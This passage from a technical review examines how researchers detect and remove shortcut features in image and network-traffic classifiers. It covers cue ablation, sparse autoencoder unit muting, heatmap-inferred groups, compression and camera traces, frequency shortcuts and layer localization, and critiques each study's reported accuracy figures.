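| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
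| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 25.5% | 37.9% |

Removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, most of all on ransomware, where the classifier has to distinguish ten families. Setting server names to zero slightly raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that removing the names consistently lowers accuracy. The classifiers also appear to have been trained on the altered packets. If so, the drops in accuracy show how much useful information a field carried rather than how much the original classifier relied on it.

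The ranking can also put shortcuts near the bottom. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a classifier exploits must share some information with the label, so shortcuts should appear near the top. But a field that shares only a little information can rank low, and two fields can determine the label together even if neither shares any information with it individually. Suppose malware packets are exactly those in which two particular bits differ, and all four combinations of the bits are equally common. Each bit alone has zero mutual information with the label, so BiasSeeker would rank both at the bottom, though a neural network could easily learn the rule.

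The most convincing part of the study is a comparison between two networks, which serves the same purpose as testing on radiographs from another hospital. The researchers measured how much the distribution of each field differed between traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 2.36 for the TCP window size, which is how much data the receiver can accept, and 0.06 for packet length. A classifier that identifies apps by window size will probably fail when the connection changes, even if it does well in every test on the original network.

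Judging whether a feature is a shortcut still requires deciding where the classifier will be used. Wang and colleagues point out that a server name can be a legitimate cue for identifying an app but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware developers can change it. In an industrial network whose layout never changes, even the machines' addresses might be useful evidence.

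## Experiments that remove the suspected feature

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse photograph and the "horse" score fell, they measured directly what their heatmaps had only suggested. For a classifier f and an input x, the effect of removing a cue is

f(x) − f(x without the cue)

If removing a cue has a large effect on the classifier's output, the classifier relied on that cue for that input. A heatmap at best estimates this effect, and the estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the garbage-truck watermark that Anders and colleagues tested.

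Removing a cue can't show that it is spurious, since erasing a legitimate cue, such as the lung edge in a radiograph, would lower the score too. The experiment also works only if it removes the cue and nothing else, which is hard to guarantee. Researchers have tried removing cues from images, from the network's representations and from the data used to refit the last layer.

### Erasing the cue from the image

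The crudest approach is to drop every image that contains the cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for chest drains in CheXpert and a second radiograph collection, and the performance of pneumothorax classifiers fell. This suggests that the classifiers relied on the drains, but patients without a drain may also have smaller lung collapses that are harder to see, which could explain the drop.

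Comparing the same patient with and without the cue avoids that problem. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image-generating model to erase a pacemaker from a radiograph, then measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. The researchers validated this method on classifiers trained with three strengths of correlation between shortcut and label.

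However, the editing model can learn the same correlation as the classifier. *RadEdit* (2023) shows a radiograph with both a collapsed lung and a drain, where using an earlier editing method to remove only the collapse also removed the drain. An auditor testing whether the drain alone produces a "collapsed lung" output would see the score fall and might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the lung. *RadEdit* prevents this by using outlines of the collapse and the drain to change one and preserve the other, which requires someone to know already that the drain matters.

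### Muting a unit inside the network

An auditor can edit the network's representation instead of the images. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor sets one unit's activation to zero, rebuilds the representation from the other units, and runs the rest of the network on the result.

A small effect from muting one unit is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the cue. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring parts of the image changed the classifier's output much more than muting any of eight selected units did. Muting a unit throughout the image lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.007 when the unit was muted only at its most active location. Muting random units throughout the image had almost no effect, so the selected units mattered slightly. The classifier's evidence seems to be spread over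 many units and places.

The effect can also depend on which SAE the auditor happened to train. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a unit from one SAE, then removed its closest match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, and compared the resulting changes in the output of two general-purpose image networks. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, summed over many images, the pair passed when

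‖δ′ − δ‖² ≤ 0.25 ‖δ‖²

A match whose effect is identical but half as strong barely passes under this rule. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the second SAE had random directions. Even two units with identical directions can have different effects if they are active on different parts of the image. An auditor should therefore repeat a muting experiment with several SAEs before drawing conclusions about the network.

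### Skin lesions and Waterbirds

Ahsan and colleagues repeated their experiment with three seeds. They trained SAEs on the layer before the output of two networks, ResNet50 and AlexNet. They muted the 1% of SAE units that correlated most strongly with the shortcut in a small annotated set, then passed the rebuilt representation to the unchanged output layer.

The skin-lesion photographs that Ahsan and colleagues use contain the shortcut that Le and colleagues studied, a coloured bandage that appears beside many benign lesions and almost no malignant ones. The worst group is therefore malignant lesions with a bandage. For details of the data, Ahsan and colleagues refer to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025). Its supplementary material explains that Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues made this group by hand, cutting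 bandages out of unused training images and pasting them onto photographs of malignant lesions. If Ahsan and colleagues used the same images, their test isolates the bandage well, though a network might also react to traces of the pasting.

They compared muting with two methods that use the same annotations to train. One refits the last layer on balanced groups, and the other trains on groups cut to equal size. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 annotated images per group.

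| Network and data | Unrepaired | Muting 1% of units (25 / 200) | Refitted last layer (25 / 200) | Equal-sized groups (25 / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |

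Muting gave an impressive result for ResNet50 on skin lesions, raising worst-group accuracy by about 40 points, and 25 annotations per group worked as well as 200. With 25, both competing methods did worse than the unrepaired network, probably because they had to learn a classifier from about 100 images, while muting used the annotations only to rank units. Average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. Since the test set has 100 images from each group, the average for the other three groups must have risen from about 84% to about 86%.

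The reported variation between seeds is only a few tenths of a point, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from having 100 test images in the group. A score of 75 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 65% and 83%. The improvement is far larger than this uncertainty.

Muting also helped AlexNet, but both competing methods beat muting at all four annotation levels on Waterbirds and at the two higher levels on skin lesions. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the steady ResNet50 results to units that clearly encode the bandage. If that is right, AlexNet's SAE may have separated the cues less cleanly. An auditor can't tell beforehand whether a network will behave like ResNet50 or AlexNet.

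### Why muting most of the units did so little harm

Ahsan and colleagues also muted larger shares of the units. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They conclude that the shortcut and core features are stably separated, which means that users needn't tune the share carefully.

Another possible explanation is that many units were idle. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 units, of which 100 activate more when the shortcut is present, 300 activate less, and 600 never activate. An idle unit correlates with nothing, so it falls in the middle of the ranking. Muting the top 70% would then affect only the 100 shortcut units, because the other 600 muted units never activate. Ahsan and colleagues do not report how many of their units were active.

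The task may also need few units, since it only requires telling waterbirds from landbirds. The remaining 30% of the units may contain plenty of evidence about the bird. Wong and colleagues' sparse toxicity filter relied almost entirely on five features.

Under either explanation, the muted units are not a list of shortcuts. Muting 1% of the units and muting 70% gave similar accuracy, so accuracy can't show which of the other units muted at 70% encoded the background, which encoded the bird and which did nothing.

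Muting the same number of random units would be a useful control, but Ahsan and colleagues don't report one. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes this control. Zeroing the 50 units with the largest weights lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random units gave 19.2%. A second control would pass the images through the SAE with nothing muted, because the imperfect reconstruction could itself change the predictions.

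Even if muting the selected SAE units has a clearly different effect from muting random units, that would not show that the SAE had discovered a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well five SAE units could predict concepts in language models, and SAEs with parts frozen at random values did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. Muting may therefore be a good repair even if the descriptions of the muted units are unreliable.

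### Shortcuts that match the label perfectly

Ahsan and colleagues' annotated images included some that broke the correlation. When the training labels contain no such exceptions, a repair needs another source of information, such as human judgment. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained a classifier to predict professions from biographies in which gender matched profession perfectly. The researchers then inspected the SAE units that influenced its output and muted 55 that they judged irrelevant to the profession. This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and it worked as well as using gender labels to find and mute the 55 units with the most influence on gender predictions.

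*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post about this experiment, reports that a classifier trained on the biased biographies with gender-related words deleted reached 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased biographies. The comparison used a single random seed, but it suggests that the task was easier than it looks, because the shortcut consisted largely of words that anyone could have listed.

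Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tried a harder version with chest radiographs in November 2026. Their training set had 1,152 images, one per patient, and the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis in every image. They kept a pretrained radiograph network frozen and trained only a linear output layer on the average of its patch vectors. They estimated the directions in the representation that encode the drain using the SAE units that a language model had picked out, as described earlier.

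They then trained the output layer with a penalty for using those directions. If w is the layer's weights and v is a direction of length 1, moving the representation one unit along v changes the score by w·v. The simplest version adds λ(w·v)² to the training error, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

Penalizing the weight on a suspected feature can work even when the labels don't distinguish it from the real one. Suppose the lung-edge and drain features both equal 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one, and the score is a × edge + b × drain. Every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits the training data equally well. Adding the penalty λb² to the training loss makes b = 0 the best choice, so the classifier uses only the lung edge. The drain remains in the representation, where a separate detector could still find it.

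The plain model's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, and the same layer trained on data balanced by group reached 56.0%. Penalising a direction computed from drain annotations closed most of this gap, as did methods that delete the direction from the representation. When the directions came from the language model's choices, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in side and position, or because the language model had also picked out other cues. Penalising eight random directions would be a useful comparison.

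These percentages come from a test set with only 25 patients in each group, so each patient is worth 4 points. An accuracy of 56% is 14 patients out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 75%. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs, but this does not make the test set larger. All the models were tested on the same patients, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable. Still, a model reported to exceed balanced training may have classified only one or two more patients correctly.

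None of these models would be useful in a hospital. Even 56% is a poor score, because a coin toss would be right about half the time in any group. Averaging the patch vectors may be partly responsible for the low scores, because a thin lung edge occupies few patches. Removing a shortcut can improve a model only as far as the remaining evidence allows.

### How much help the language model had

Fel and colleagues present this experiment as autonomous identification of the shortcut, but the language model's instructions contained hints. Even the broader of the two sets pointed it towards medical equipment, and the narrower set stated that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain. The language model selected 38 units under the broader instructions and selected 18 of them again under the narrower ones.

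Drain labels also entered the procedure in two places. One was the balanced set of 600 radiographs that the researchers used to turn the chosen units into directions. Within each class, they compared the 40% of images that activated the units most with the 40% that activated them least. This comparison requires sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them, and the original training set had neither. An auditor who hadn't thought of drains couldn't have balanced the images this way, although a random sample from an ordinary archive would contain some such patients.

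The researchers also chose every setting, including the penalty strength and the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients grouped by drain status. An auditor without drain labels would need another way to choose these settings and might choose badly.

The drain labels came from an automatic detector and a public set of shortcut labels, so some patients may be in the wrong group. The experiment is fairly good evidence that units chosen by a language model can replace drain annotations when estimating the directions to penalise, but the full procedure still depended on those annotations.

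### Inferring the groups from heatmaps

Heatmaps can replace the missing group labels in a different way. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, in *ExMap* (2024), built on the heatmap clustering that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the horse tag. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image in a held-out set.
2. Cluster the heatmaps, and treat each combination of cluster and class label as a group.
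3. Refit the last layer on data balanced across these inferred groups.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for this method, for an earlier method that clusters the network's representations instead, and for refitting on the true groups. UrbanCars contains city and country cars in matching surroundings. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 99% of the time.

| Data | Unrepaired | Groups from representations | Groups from heatmaps | True groups |
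|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, nearby object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Inferred groups worked nearly as well as true groups on the first three collections. Using heatmaps to infer the groups added only 0.8 to 2.3 points over clustering the representations, so most of the gain came from refitting on inferred groups, whichever method produced them.

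Chakraborty and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. The unrepaired network's accuracy fell by 53.9 points. Refitting on the true groups cut the drop to 29.9 points, and refitting on the heatmap groups cut it to 17.5. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy above 90% can therefore still depend heavily on the background. Part of the drop may instead occur because a bird on a blank background looks unlike anything in the training set.

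*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that separate disease from confounders such as the patient's sex. Analysing the representations revealed differences between the repaired models that the classification scores had missed. The best models combined disentanglement with rebalanced training data.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. On *UrbanCars*, the unrepaired network lost 8.2 points when images had a mismatched background and 14.2 when they had a mismatched nearby object. Refitting with true background labels cut the background loss to 0.3 points but raised the object loss to 29.2. Refitting with object labels cut the object loss to 0.5 points but raised the background loss to 16.3. *ExMap* reduced the background loss to 5.9 points and the object loss to 9.9, though the network still lost 30.7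 points when both were mismatched. A hospital that removed its classifier's reliance on drains should therefore check whether the classifier now relies more on something else, such as the text that portable machines print on the image.

### Repair without knowing the shortcut

Kuhn and colleagues go further than *ExMap* and delete the suspected regions. They divide the held-out images into two clusters, look for patches typical of one cluster and unlike the other, and have a language model describe them. A person or a scoring rule can then identify which cluster contains a shortcut. The rule gives a higher score to a cluster that consists mostly of one class and in which the classifier is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the others.

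For each new image, the method drops the patches that resemble the shortcut. A transformer accepts any number of patches, so the dropped ones don't have to be replaced with a grey square. Finally, the researchers refit the last layer on images without those patches. They report that both worst-group and average accuracy improved, and participants in their user study mostly agreed with the scoring rule about which cluster held the shortcut.

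Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, remove directions from the representation without requiring anyone to identify the cue. They reason that if a classifier gives images from different classes the same label, it may be using something those images share. Their method takes confident predictions on held-out data, both right and wrong, and finds a few directions that are enough on their own to reproduce those predictions. It then refits the last layer to minimise

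λ × (error on the full representations) / (error using only the suspected directions)

This fraction is small when the layer classifies the images correctly but does badly with the suspected directions alone.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on medical images and online comments as well as birds. In their CheXpert task, each group is a combination of race, gender and whether the radiograph shows any finding. In CivilComments, where comments are labelled for toxicity, the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

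| Data | Unrepaired | Last layer refitted without group labels | *ShortcutProbe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 22.0% (90.8%) | 72.7% (78.7%) | 75.0% (79.0%) |
| CivilComments | 58.5% (92.2%) | 76.6% (85.8%) | 79.9% (88.5%) |
| Waterbirds | 80.3% (93.3%) | 90.3% (95.0%) | 90.8% (95.0%) |

On CheXpert, refitting the last layer with only class labels produced 50.7 of the 53 points of improvement. Both repairs also lowered average accuracy by about 12 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the classifier more likely to predict the rarer class, and only a little from removing a shortcut.

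The definition of a shortcut is also too broad, because two classes can share core features. If a classifier mistakes a goose for a duck because of its feet, the method could treat feet as a shortcut.

An ablation on CheXpert strengthens these doubts. Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, and the method still improved worst-group accuracy. Performance was worst when they left out the term for suspected directions. Penalising directions evidently helps even when there is no reason to think they carry a shortcut, so better worst-group accuracy after a repair does not confirm that the repair removed the suspected feature. To confirm that, the researchers would have to change the race or gender cues in the input and check that the output no longer changes.

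## Shortcuts that have no location

A chest drain, a source tag and a bird feeder each occupy part of an image, so a heatmap can mark them. But a scanner's noise, or the compression setting a hospital uses to save its files, affects every pixel, so there is no one place to mark. People also rarely see such cues.

### How a heatmap hides a uniform cue

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the class activation map had the values 2, 0, 0 and 6, and the output was their average, 2. Suppose the network has one more channel, which responds to a scanner's noise and adds 3 to every cell.

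| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scanner cue | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| With the scanner cue | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Either map after rescaling | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The output rises from 2 to 5, so the scanner now accounts for 60% of it. But plotting software usually applies min-max rescaling before drawing a map, subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The top left cell was (2 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 0.33 and is now (5 − 3)/(9 − 3) = 0.33. All four cells match, so the auditor sees the same picture as before, with its hot spot on the drain.

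Dividing by the maximum alone would give 0.56, 0.33, 0.33 and 1, which would look like a faint glow that most people would take for noise. Printing the map's average next to the picture would show that something had changed, but not what had changed.

Real traces are rarely this uniform, which can make the heatmap more misleading. Compression artefacts are strongest around sharp edges, so a channel that responds to them might be most active along the edge of the lung. The heatmap would then be hottest where a radiologist wants it to be. The lack of a compact target may also help explain why heatmaps did so badly on the planted background blur.

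Comparing heatmaps from different networks can recover some of the missing information. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues compared an audited network's heatmaps with those of a network that predicts sex, using a third network trained on balanced data as a reference. As they balanced the audited network's training data, the correlation between the first two networks' heatmaps, after controlling for the reference, fell from strongly positive to negative for face photographs, but only towards zero for chest radiographs. They suggest that the evidence of sex is local in faces and diffuse in radiographs, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on two datasets, and they did not test it with a diffuse cue of known origin.

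### Camera and compression traces

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Its quality setting controls how much it discards, and chroma subsampling stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. A camera's lens, sensor and built-in software also leave traces in the image.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 pretrained image networks. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to predict how an image had been processed. The most sensitive networks were those trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions. For some of these, the classifier correctly identified which of six compression levels had been used on an image more than 80% of the time.

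Camera traces are harder to isolate because photographers choose equipment to suit the subject. A network that sees a bird, for example, could guess that the photographer used a long lens. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each image, which left too little to recognise the subject. Every caption-trained network still identified the correct camera manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time, and some did so over 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

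In August 2026 Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tried to explain where this sensitivity comes from. Their hypothesis is that the traces correlate with image content in the training data, so a network that learns to name the content also learns to use the traces. They used three measures:

- *Metadata prediction* is how accurately a linear classifier identifies the trace from frozen features.
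- *Semantic prediction* is how accurately the features identify what the image shows, using the labels of the most similar training images.
- *Semantic prediction distraction* is how much the trace interferes with that. For processing traces, the researchers give the training images of the correct class the same setting as the test image and all other classes a different one, then reverse the arrangement. The score is the difference in accuracy. A network that scored 80% in one arrangement and 74% in the other would have a distraction of 6 points.

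For cameras, the distraction measure uses 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a smartphone and one with an older digital camera. The task is to find a photograph's partner, and the score is how much success depends on whether the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query photograph. Distraction comes closer to measuring whether a classifier relies on metadata than metadata prediction does, which measures whether the features encode it. However, distraction tests a simple classifier built on the features, not a deployed one.

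#### How strong the correlations are

The researchers measured the correlation between compression settings and ImageNet classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far a table of classes against settings departs from independence, N is the number of images, and k is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V was 0.047 for the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger version with about 21,000 classes.

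Both values are low, and part of each could be due to chance. In a table this size, random variation would produce an uncorrected V of about 0.03 for the standard collection and 0.04 for the larger one. After correcting for this, the values are roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so the larger collection still has the stronger correlation.

In all four architectures tested, networks pretrained on the larger collection encoded more metadata and showed more distraction. But they had also seen more images and finer categories, so Stojnić and colleagues also ran controlled experiments.

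#### The controlled training runs

For ImageNet, they defined 22 compression settings (11 quality levels, each with two kinds of chroma subsampling) and randomly assigned one to each class. They recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, the setting is independent of the class, and at p = 100%, every image in a class has the same setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

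As p rose, the networks' features predicted compression better and distraction grew. Accuracy on the ordinary test images barely changed when the correlation was weak and fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images, so relying on the shortcut would have raised the score on a test set from the same source. The same pattern appeared in two vision transformers and in a version of the experiment that resized images instead of recompressing them.

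The features also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had manipulated only compression. This suggests that the networks learned to use fine pixel-level detail in general.

The network trained on the original ImageNet encoded compression better than the one trained at p = 0, and Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet's natural correlations matter. The difference could also come from the random setting that every image received at p = 0, because random variation during training is a standard way to make a network ignore something. The original network was trained without this added variation, so it might have remained sensitive to compression even without any correlation.

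Their experiment with generated images fits this alternative. They trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression setting. The network still identified compression levels 30% of the time (guessing gives 17%) and was about as easily distracted as one trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its training photographs. The network may also have stayed sensitive to compression because compression never varied during training. The accuracy gain on matched test images is better evidence of a learned shortcut, because lack of variation alone would not produce it.

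For camera data, they used Re-LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned images, about 40 million of which carry camera information. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and wedding photographs differed from eyewear photographs in aperture. They trained caption-matching networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which V was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. These values aren't comparable with ImageNet's, since each camera label combines four attributes.

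The subset with the strongest correlation consistently produced the most distraction and the worst semantic prediction, while the subset with the weakest correlation tended to produce the least distraction. Metadata prediction did not clearly rank the subsets, so an auditor who measured only encoding would have missed the difference.

#### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks trained on the original ImageNet. One adds random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the training images. The other leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a linear layer after it. They train this layer against a classifier that predicts the compression setting, so that the classifier's predictions become uninformative while the layer's output stays close to the original features. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

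| Measure | Guessing | Original | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting compression | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Predicting resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Predicting camera manufacturer | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Naming the object | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Distraction, compression (points) | | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
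| Distraction, resizing (points) | | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction, camera type (points) | | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Distraction fell by more than half in most cases, while accuracy dropped by up to 1.7 points. The added layer learned only from compression labels, yet it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. On *UrbanCars*, by contrast, removing one shortcut had strengthened another. Compression, resizing and camera traces probably share the same kind of fine detail, while a street and a nearby object are separate cues.

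Augmentation also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. Changing colours and blurring images also weakens reliance on texture and colour, so the gain can't all be attributed to the traces.

Networks trained with strong compression correlations were also better at detecting AI-generated images, a task for which pixel-level traces are legitimate evidence.

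Metadata prediction, distraction and the added layer all need labels for the trace. An auditor can create compression labels by recompressing images, but camera labels have to come from records, which many collections lack. In both cases, someone must first suspect the trace.

### Frequency shortcuts

A search over spatial frequencies needs no such labels. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Each wave extends across the whole image, so a cue made of a few frequencies may have no location.

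Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the network's error grew. They then tested the network on images containing only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras, 80% of Siamese cats and 54% of container ships.

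They also applied each class's filter to images of the other classes. The container ship filter made the network label 19% of those images as container ships, and the zebra filter made it label 12% as zebras. In a network trained on pictures with altered textures, the Siamese cat filter caused 55% of the other images to be labelled as Siamese cats. A high rate of such errors suggests that the frequencies themselves push the output towards the class.

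Not all of this is clearly a shortcut. Stripes are part of what "zebra" means, so they are a core feature by the definition used here. The problem is that the network used little else. It confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

Testing frequencies one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and would take an estimated 8,500 hours on the full ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) introduce a method that takes 220 hours. It tries random sets of frequency patches, keeps the sets on which the network does best for each class, and searches within those using smaller patches. On the ten-class subset, it found strong frequency shortcuts for six classes, while the older method found them for two. On the full ImageNet, both CNNs and transformers had frequency shortcuts.

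The strongest example was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs in that class and 94% of the filtered ones. An image stripped of 95% of its frequencies may look like a mesh whatever it originally showed, so the 94% would be more informative alongside the false alarms that the 2023 study counted. High accuracy on filtered images also shows only that the remaining frequencies are enough for the network to recognise the class. The network may use other evidence too.

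The search returns a pattern of dots in the frequency spectrum, which someone still has to interpret. Repeated runs on aeroplane images found different frequencies that produced similar line-like patterns, so the dots from any one run aren't a stable description of the cue.

### Can sparse features expose a global cue?

A sparse autoencoder could in principle give a scanner its own unit, active in every patch of every image from that machine. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on prostate cancer tissue in *EXPOSE*. They used 8,141 tissue samples, each imaged under two protocols, and aligned the two images so that both showed the same biology. They trained an autoencoder with 3,840 units on the features of a pathology network and averaged each unit's activation over the whole image, which discards location.

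The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell the two protocols apart and set the units with the largest weights to zero. Finally, they trained a classifier on images from only one protocol to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Zeroing the units improved its performance on images from other protocols, though the best number of units to zero depended on whether the test images came from a protocol used in training. The units only partly separated scanner information from biology.

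This is fairly good evidence that sparse units can carry a global trace. But the classifier found them using protocol labels, so the result doesn't show that an auditor reading the units would have recognised them. The patches that most activate a scanner unit might show tumour, healthy tissue or blank glass, with nothing visible in common.

Even units with ordinary meanings can mislead an auditor who looks only at their most active patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined CLIP, whose transformer layers mix information between patches. One unit, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but tracing its activation back to the input pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. At a late layer, about 14 of the first 100 units activated somewhere other than where their evidence was. Such units were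 rare before the ninth layer.

Han and colleagues tested their tracing method by pasting the highest-ranked patches into a blank image. This restored a unit's activation better than pasting in the patches where the unit was most active. Tracing should help with any unit whose evidence is in some part of the image. For a true scanner trace, the result would spread over the whole image, which is a hint, but a person would still have to guess the cause.

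### No single layer holds the shortcut

Sparse methods usually examine only one layer, often the last. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a shortcut sits in one part of a network. They divided four architectures into six blocks each and used three biased datasets: small photographs whose class matched a handwritten digit in the corner, birds on matching backgrounds, and faces in which hair colour matched gender.

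For each dataset, they trained one network on unbiased images and another on biased images, and called the difference in their error on unbiased test images the damage. They then trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from biased images and the rest from unbiased ones. Both networks trained side by side, so that every block had the same amount of training and could adapt to its neighbours.

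On the photographs with digits, training a single block on unbiased images removed at most 76% of the damage, in a ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. Training one block on biased images and the other five on unbiased images caused at most 10% of the damage. In a ResNet-18, the shares of damage removed by each of the six blocks added up to 144%, while the shares caused by each added up to 11%, so the blocks interact.

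The results for the last layer matter most for audits. The table covers the ResNet-18 with the stronger bias, which affected more than 99% of the biased training images.

| Data | Error, unbiased training | Error, biased training | Damage removed by training only the last layer on unbiased images | Damage caused by training only the last layer on biased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the corner | 4.3% | 25.3% | 76% | 0.1% |
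| Birds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% | 0.4% |
| Faces | 5.9% | 19.4% | 80% | 6.2% |

A last layer trained on biased images did almost no harm when the earlier blocks had been trained on unbiased ones. The earlier blocks therefore have to make the shortcut easy to use before the last layer will rely on it. Once they do, retraining the last layer still leaves between a fifth and a third of the damage. For the digits, that means an error of about 9% instead of 4.3%. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the remaining damage to core features that the earlier blocks had lost.

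A shortcut may appear in the last layer only as a raised value on a feature that seems legitimate. For example, if compression artefacts in an early block strengthen a "lung edge" feature, an auditor will find a large weight on the lung edge and nothing for compression. Inspecting the last layer also can't reveal core features that never reached it. It is still a sensible place to start, because everything that affects the output passes through it.

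The digits entered mostly in early or middle blocks and gender mostly in late ones, so no fixed layer suits every audit. Stojnić and colleagues found a related pattern for compression, which, unlike these cues, covers the whole image evenly. All their ResNet-50s encoded compression strongly after two of five blocks. In deeper blocks, the trace weakened in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting stronger in the one trained with a strong correlation. Measuring a suspected trace at several depths is therefore more informative than measuring it at only one.

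### Tests that can detect a global cue

The easiest test is to train a small classifier on the features to predict which hospital or scanner each image came from. It is best to cover most of each image, as Ramos and colleagues did, so that the classifier doesn't rely on differences between patients. Accuracy near chance is reassuring but not conclusive. Fel and colleagues found that after some methods of removing a cue from a network's features, a linear classifier could no longer recover it but a quadratic one could. For example, if a feature is always 0 for one scanner and equally often +1 or −1 for another, a single cut-off classifies at most 75% of a balanced set of images correctly, while squaring the feature separates the scanners perfectly.

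Being able to predict the source from a network doesn't show that the network relies on it either. Achara and colleagues trained one network on chest radiographs in which sex almost always matched the diagnosis, and another on balanced data. Sex was about equally easy to predict from both networks (AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91), but the balanced network had much higher worst-group accuracy.

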